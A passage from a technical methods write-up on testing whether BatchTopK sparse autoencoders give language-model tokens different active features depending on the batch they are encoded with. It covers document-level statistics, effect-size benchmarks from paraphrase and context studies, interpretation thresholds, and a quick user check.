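The experiment also needs a case in which an effect is certain. The researcher can fill one batch with the companions that have the most scores above θ and another with those that have the fewest. The cutoff will be higher in the first batch. These two batches also show the largest changes that the available text could produce.

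### Documents as independent units

Tokens from one document resemble one another, so thousands of them provide less evidence than the same number of independent tokens. Suppose we want to test whether legal text in general is denser than average. With k = 64, a sample of 50 legal documents, each 4,096 tokens long, averages 65 features per token under the fixed threshold. As in the earlier example, the standard deviation across tokens is 20 and the intraclass correlation is 0.1.

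| Unit | Number | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 204,800 | 0.04 | 64.9 to 65.1 |
| Documents | 50 | 0.90 | 63.2 to 66.8 |

The difference for one feature appears to be 23 standard errors if we treat each token as an independent sample, but it is only 1.1 if we treat each document as one, which could easily be chance. The 204,800 tokens carry about as much information on this question as 500 independent tokens would.

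A simple remedy is to calculate one number for each document and use only those numbers in the statistics. Another is to estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which here means repeatedly drawing whole documents from the data with replacement. Mei and Ma similarly resampled their original prompts, not the individual variants made from them.

Testing whether topics or templates in general shift the cutoff requires several of each. Two hundred articles on tax law give good evidence about tax law, but they cover only one topic. Random companions should also be drawn separately for each document, so that one unusual set doesn't affect many results.

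### A scale from rewording and added context

Researchers have measured how active features change when the text itself changes, which gives a rough scale for judging a batch effect. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* compared texts with paraphrases that kept their meaning. It averaged each text's token vectors into one vector and encoded that vector with a TopK autoencoder trained on GPT-2.

With 12,288 features and k = 128, 69 percent of the features active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase. The reported gap between true and mismatched paraphrases implies that about 45 percent stayed active on a mismatched one, so a fair amount of the overlap is not specific to meaning. Features active on at least half of the vectors stayed active 96 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for rare features (those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of vectors).

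Those rates depend heavily on the model and the text. Rare features stayed active 47 percent of the time on a second, larger set of GPT-2 paraphrases, but 93 percent of the time in a similar test on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Adding context before a word can change which features are active on it. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put up to five adjectives in front of a noun and compared the features active on the noun with and without them. In 200 sequences, the noun typically lost between 20 and 60 percent of its original features, and the loss grew with the number of adjectives. If features simply added up, "yellow shovel" would keep the features of "shovel" and gain some for "yellow".

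Bolik and colleagues' loss rate has the same formula as the suppression rate, but it uses the bare noun where the suppression rate uses the fixed threshold. In their experiment the vectors changed, so a feature could be lost whatever its original score, whereas a batch can remove only features with scores between the fixed threshold and the cutoff. They did not test BatchTopK, and they note that TopK could not pass their test because it can add a feature only by dropping another.

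Mei and Ma used 1,000 prompts to compare the effects of different kinds of prompt changes across 27 autoencoders and eight language models. In all 27 autoencoders, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper produced larger recurring changes in feature strength than small edits to wording or punctuation. The gap was 0.87 on a scale where each autoencoder's average response is 1. This figure gives a rough size for the difference, but it can't be converted into a share of features lost.

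By these standards, a suppression rate of 30 percent would be comparable to the effect of rewording the text, while 2 percent would be far smaller. But some of the effect of rewording may be justified, because the language model's input has changed. Changing only the batch changes nothing about the token, so a batch effect is less acceptable than an equally large effect of rewording.

The best scale for judging the size of the effect would come from the same autoencoder. The researcher could add adjectives to nouns in the test documents, run the language model again and apply the fixed threshold to both versions. Each noun appears in both versions, so there is a matching token to compare, which a free paraphrase often lacks.

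### Interpreting the results

The researcher should set the limits for a serious and a negligible effect before looking at the results. The suggested limit below for a serious effect is 20 percent, the low end of the losses that Bolik and colleagues found. The suggested limit for a negligible effect is 2 percent, which is small compared with all the rewording results except those for the most stable features. "Change" means the suppression rate plus the inflation rate.

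| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The change is above 20% on a typical document, far above the random setting, and remains after norm matching | A serious effect of homogeneous batches |
| The change is below 2%, and the interval across documents excludes anything much larger | A negligible effect |
| The change is large at first but falls to the random level after norm matching | Token norms |
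| The change falls towards zero as batches grow | Chance differences in small batches |
| Random batches differ from the fixed threshold by as much as the others | A poorly estimated threshold |
| TopK features change with the batch | An error in the code |

Results between 2 and 20 percent would need a closer look at the loss and individual features. The earlier hypothetical example, in which a typical document gains or loses about a tenth of its features, falls in this range.

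A natural comparison for a batch effect on the language model's loss is the increase that the autoencoder already causes. Levinson's ordinary autoencoder for GPT-2 large raised the loss by 0.087, from a baseline of 3.47. A batch effect of 0.009 would make that increase about 10 percent larger, while one of 0.001 would hardly matter for most purposes.

A feature that a user needs can lose half its activations even when the overall change is 2 percent. The firing-rate ratios would show this loss, provided that it also appears in documents not used to pick the feature.

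If norms explain the effect, the problem may be the fixed threshold rather than the batch rule. Deciding which rule is better then requires comparing their reconstruction error and loss, because the overlap shows only that their results differ.

### A quick check for users

Someone who only wants to use an autoencoder can check for batch effects in a few minutes. The check takes one saved activation vector x and encodes it alone, in two different batches, and then alone again:

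```
first  = encode([x])[0]
with_A = encode([x] + batch_A)[0]
with_B = encode([x] + batch_B)[0]
last   = encode([x])[0]
```

Batch A could be the token's own document, and batch B could be a set of tokens from unrelated texts. All four outputs should have the same active features with the same values, apart from rounding.

Testing one token is not enough, since it may have no scores near the cutoff and pass by luck. A hundred tokens from several documents make a better test. If an autoencoder fails, the number of active features on a token encoded alone can help identify the cause. Under BatchTopK, that number is exactly k, provided the token has at least k positive scores. A difference between the first and last outputs suggests that the software is updating its threshold during use, as some libraries do in training mode.

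Very small differences in value are normal, because computers may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. These differences occasionally switch a feature on or off if its score is almost equal to the threshold. Repeating the check at higher numerical precision should remove such cases, but it will not remove a real batch effect.

An autoencoder can pass this test and still have a badly chosen threshold. If someone estimated θ from tax documents alone, each token would still get the same features in every batch, so the autoencoder would pass. Comparing the average L0 on varied text with the intended k can reveal the mistake.
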